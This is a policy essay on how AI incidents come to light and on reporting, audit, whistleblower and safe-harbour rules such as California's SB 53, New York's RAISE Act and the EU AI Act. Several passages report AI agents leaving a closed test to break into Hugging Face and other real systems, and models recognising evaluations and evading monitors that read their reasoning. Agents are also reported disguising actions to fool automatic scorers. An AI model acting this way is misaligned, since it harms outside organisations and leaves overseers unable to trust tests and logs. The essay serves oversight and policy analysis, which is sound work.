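Anthropic saw no sign of misconduct this severe in its checks before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI had a similar gap in April 2025, when it released a flattering model without a test for flattery. A company can close such gaps by adding the missing test, as Anthropic has now done.

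A test is harder to repair if the model can recognise it. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass them and still cause harm in use. More capable models are likely to be better at detecting the small clues that a situation is artificial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), describes more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

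After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous model, never did. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. The improvement may be real, but six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It told readers to consider such results together with its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

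A clean test result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a violation. By the 3/n rule used for Pieces' hallucination rate, its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent. But if the model recognised 270 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its usual conduct, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the rate there could be as high as 3/30, or 10 percent. The tester therefore needs to know how many runs the model recognised. Counting the runs in which it wrote this down gives only a minimum, because models don't always write down everything that affects their behaviour.

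Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic recreated the malicious package incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if the target had been real, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked real systems. The results are consistent with both possibilities, and Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world.

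### What a complete log makes possible

The strongest argument for relying on the companies is that no outsider could have found most of these incidents. Two victims had missed the attacks on their own systems. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which let it find three incidents within two days of starting to look. The earlier cases had no comparable records, and Rite Aid's first system could not even record whether an alert was right.

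AI can also read far more logs than people could. A person who read one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to get through the 481 million that Anthropic searched, and a minute is far too short for the runs in its four incidents, which each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Searching real use also avoids part of the awareness problem, because it doesn't require a test that the model will mistake for real use.

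AI reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the main incidents, those designed to block actions as they happened worked reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the situation as a simulation in which nobody was being harmed. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts from OpenAI and describes those agents as often unreliable.

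Models may also interfere with the record of their actions. METR found that OpenAI's agents had successfully disguised some actions, though only on a small scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are compatible because an intact log can still give a misleading picture of what an agent did. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of intent to deceive human reviewers.

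Someone also has to act on what the software finds. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Anthropic says its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In both cases, people had the relevant information, and better detection software would not have changed their decisions.

Outsiders still depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An invited reviewer, like an auditor paid by the company, has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

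The companies' logs probably contain far more failures than the public record does. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things outside evaluators would consider problematic. The three main public databases together contain 9,001 AI incidents from more than ten years. The comparison is rough, because the larger number includes failed attempts and tests in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. But it fits the earlier calculation that companies could be detecting a large share of failures while contributing very little to the public record.

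Some of the incidents affected outsiders. For example, OpenAI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Two days after Mills's article appeared, Florida's attorney general cited it when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Reporters could not test the unreleased models, but they could find people who had seen the logs.

The sequence of disclosures also affects which companies appear in the record. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the intruders, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its logs. Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. A developer that has not done so has no incidents to disclose, so it can look safer than one that searched and published what it found.

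## Rules meant to bring failures to light earlier

Anthropic found three incidents within two days of starting to look, and it started only because OpenAI had made an announcement. Several governments now have rules meant to make such discoveries depend less on chance. Most of these rules can shorten only the enforcement lag, because they apply once someone already knows of a failure. Few require anyone to look for failures that nobody has noticed.

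### What California makes companies report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains a frontier model must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

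- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, for instance through an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
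- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before any harm occurs. An incident during internal testing can count, since the state's report form must include a question about internal use. The deception category excludes only tests designed to provoke deception.

Even so, the state decided that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt, which left only the deception category. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already doubted that this category applied. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI,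 but questioned whether a break-in with little financial damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Snow spoke about two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report and METR reported that agents had disguised some of their actions. That evidence is relevant to whether the agents deceived OpenAI, but not to how much the risk of catastrophe had grown. Arnold and Llerena object that the law gets the order wrong, because officials need the information in a report to judge whether an incident was serious. Even so, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation of the hack.

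SB 53 would probably not have brought any of the earlier cases to light sooner. Rite Aid and the Dutch tax office did not train frontier models. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, far below the law's threshold of 50, and OpenAI had not lost control of its model. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without injuring anyone.

The law requires large developers to publish their safety rules, which gives outsiders more to check the developers' conduct against. The state can fine developers that break their own rules or make misleading statements about them. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

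Only the attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under that clause if they don't.

The public can't yet tell how many reports the state has received, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

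OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, also calls for the state to ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and the European Union

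New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the risk management publisher IRMI. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill amended to follow California's law more closely. It now uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack would raise the same doubts under New York's law. The reporting deadline is shorter than California's. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) gives it as 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred.

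The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes a single death and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify. But the definition covers only harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses.

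Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, to monitor them, and Article 73 requires those providers to report similar incidents.

The EU has delayed its obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before then.

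| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
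| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Set by each country | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |

The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exemption applies to the Hugging Face attack, in which one of the models was unreleased but the agents left a closed test to attack a real company. The European Commission is not known to have published any incident reports under Article 55.

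A rule like Article 73 might have saved more time in the Rite Aid case than in any of the other earlier cases. A company that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities when it identifies a serious incident. Rite Aid's staff recognised the false matches about a decade before the FTC acted. If ejecting the wrong shoppers breached their fundamental rights, this duty would have applied within about a year of the system's introduction, provided somebody responsible for reporting had learned what the guards knew.

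Article 73 alone would help a job applicant like Derek Mobley less, since nobody has established that Workday's tools discriminate. Article 72 is more useful in his case, because a provider that must study its system's performance is more likely to notice a disparity.

Automated monitoring won't find every failure, so companies also need to collect complaints from users and staff. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

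### How reporting duties can discourage looking

The reporting deadlines are counted from when a company discovers an incident, becomes aware of it or determines that it happened, so a company that never searches its logs would not have to report the incidents recorded in them. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Even if California's law had covered it, the company would have had another 15 days to report it after finding it.

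An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that finding and reporting an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business. If the company doesn't look, there is a 10 percent chance that an outsider exposes the incident anyway, which would cost $20 million because the company would look careless. Not looking therefore costs $2 million on average, $3 million less than looking. To change the company's choice, a fine for not looking would have to exceed $3 million if the authority always caught the violation, or $6 million if it caught the violation half the time.

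The example leaves out the damage a company can prevent by finding a failure early, which is often the best reason to look. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid a report by doing a careless assessment. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies aren't worse off for searching thoroughly.

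SB 53 partly adopts the first idea. Large developers must publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following their plan. But because each company writes its own plan, it could make the plan vague enough to follow easily.

Another objection is that agencies will receive more reports than they can handle. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues studied reporting systems for medicine, transport and cybersecurity in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, and they warn that broad criteria can make serious threats hard to find among minor ones. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of a few severe events and collecting the rest voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena think a wider duty to report is manageable if each report is short.

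The volume looks manageable if the reports are short. Companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September. If there were 30,000, and a short report on each took half an hour to read, an agency would need 15,000 hours to read them all, about a year's work for eight people. Investigating even a few would take far more expertise. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

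California's threshold was so high that it excluded the best-documented AI incident of the year, so the state could lower it a long way before the number of reports became the main problem. Aviation collects near misses through a voluntary system, run by NASA, in which pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes. According to Gailmard and colleagues, those who report are protected from some penalties, including suspension of a flying certificate. A similar system for AI might have collected the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

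Detailed reports could also help attackers. For example, an account of how agents escaped from a test might show somebody how to repeat it. California keeps the reports confidential for this reason, but this also rules out the kind of records request that helped expose Clearview. The state could instead publish most reports after a delay, leaving out any attack method that still worked. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face attack, and these experts could contribute only because the companies had published what they knew.

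### Auditors who depend on their clients

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported this month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check against.

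The companies hire the auditors, so they normally choose and pay them. No known term of the Accord requires auditors to report their findings to the public or an authority. The commitments include no fine for breaking them, although the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deceptive if the promise mattered to consumers.

Illinois has gone further in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have a yearly independent audit from January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the developer picks the auditor but must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The law also requires some publication of the results,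 according to *IL SB0315*, LegiScan's summary of the bill.

Access of that kind would have helped the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May.

Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. If OpenAI had promised a pause in its framework, such an audit might have revealed that staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. An audit would have been less likely to expose the flattering GPT-4o update, because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks.

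Audits can still uncover failures that nobody has noticed, just as preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to find its fourth incident. An auditor who asks for a list of every test with internet access, instead of accepting whatever sample the company provides, may force the company to discover that it has no such list.

A regulator could make auditors less dependent on their clients by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee that all developers share. A cheaper option is to require auditors to report serious unresolved problems to the regulator, as auditors of US listed companies must do with some illegal acts. Higher standards can help even if the client still pays the auditor. In Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud, auditors revealed a larger share of cases after a tougher standard took effect.

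California twice considered requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047. A July 2025 draft of the second, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved.

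### Protecting employees, and paying them

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee must have good reason to believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If a report contributed to an employee's dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

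SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An older California law partly fills this gap by protecting other employees who report violations of SB 53, but it is less help to an engineer who sees a danger that isn't illegal.

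SB 53 would probably not have covered the OpenAI employees who wanted to tell the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, even if they had worked on safety. They feared an attack by one person, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or enormous property damage. The Canadian police are also not among the authorities the law lists.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and pass its contents to directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, staff saw agents misusing the internet in late May, and the break-in began on 11 July, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

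The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has also applied to reports of AI Act violations. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. A European guard in the position of Rite Aid's staff could use it to report unlawful handling of personal data.

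U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI-related dangers to federal authorities or Congress, even if the company had not broken the law.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive provides rewards for reporting. Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an employee to report if they expect to lose friends, future jobs and valuable shares. Employees revealed a much larger share of corporate frauds in health care, where they can be paid for reporting under the law, than in other industries, although rewards may not explain the whole difference.

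A reward based on fines wouldn't work well under California's current law, SB 53. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, but the fine for a single SB 53 violation can't exceed that amount. Even without the threshold, the largest payment for a violation would be $300,000, which may be far less than an employee's shares are worth. An employee who reported a near miss might receive nothing, because there might be no fine.

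California could offer fixed payments for useful information instead. That would also give employees less reason to wait for the damage, and the potential fine, to grow. Companies object that rewards encourage staff to bypass internal channels. The SEC reduces this problem by holding employees' place in the queue for 120 days after they report internally.

Rewards and protection cannot help employees reveal faults they don't know about, such as the one OpenAI's testers failed to recognise in the April 2025 update.

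### Permission to test

Outside researchers can find failures that nobody inside a company has noticed, as the *Gender Shades* team did with facial analysis software. But researchers who test without permission may lose their accounts or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on protecting privacy and disclosing flaws.

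Such promises would help most with the problems that Piao and colleagues found missing from many companies' disclosure policies, such as harmful or made-up answers. Researchers could run many tests from many accounts without fearing that the company would close those accounts. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and it can't waive criminal law. Even with X's permission, researchers in many countries could not legally have tested whether Grok would produce sexual images of children.

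A safe harbour can exclude anyone who steals data, harms users or publishes a dangerous method before the company has had time to fix the flaw. Those exclusions answer a company that might object that attackers will claim to be researchers. The company needs a firm deadline for the fix, or it could keep a report from being published by never finishing the repair.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find, especially when the same weakness affects several companies' models. Cybersecurity has had a shared channel since 1988. After the Morris worm disrupted computers across the early internet that year, a US defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University created a centre to coordinate work on security flaws, according to Gailmard and colleagues. More recently, a US government pilot programme warned over 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

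California has the beginnings of such a channel in the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where members of the public can report critical safety incidents. SB 53 requires the office to review companies' reports but only permits it to review the public's. The law also defines these incidents so narrowly that most of the flaws a researcher is likely to find don't qualify. A useful channel would accept reports of those flaws, pass them to every affected developer and tell the researcher what happened.

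A shared channel could have passed OpenAI's early warnings to other organisations in June and given Anthropic a reason to search its logs weeks sooner. But recipients also have to act on a warning. Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test began attacking real people and organisations on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident.
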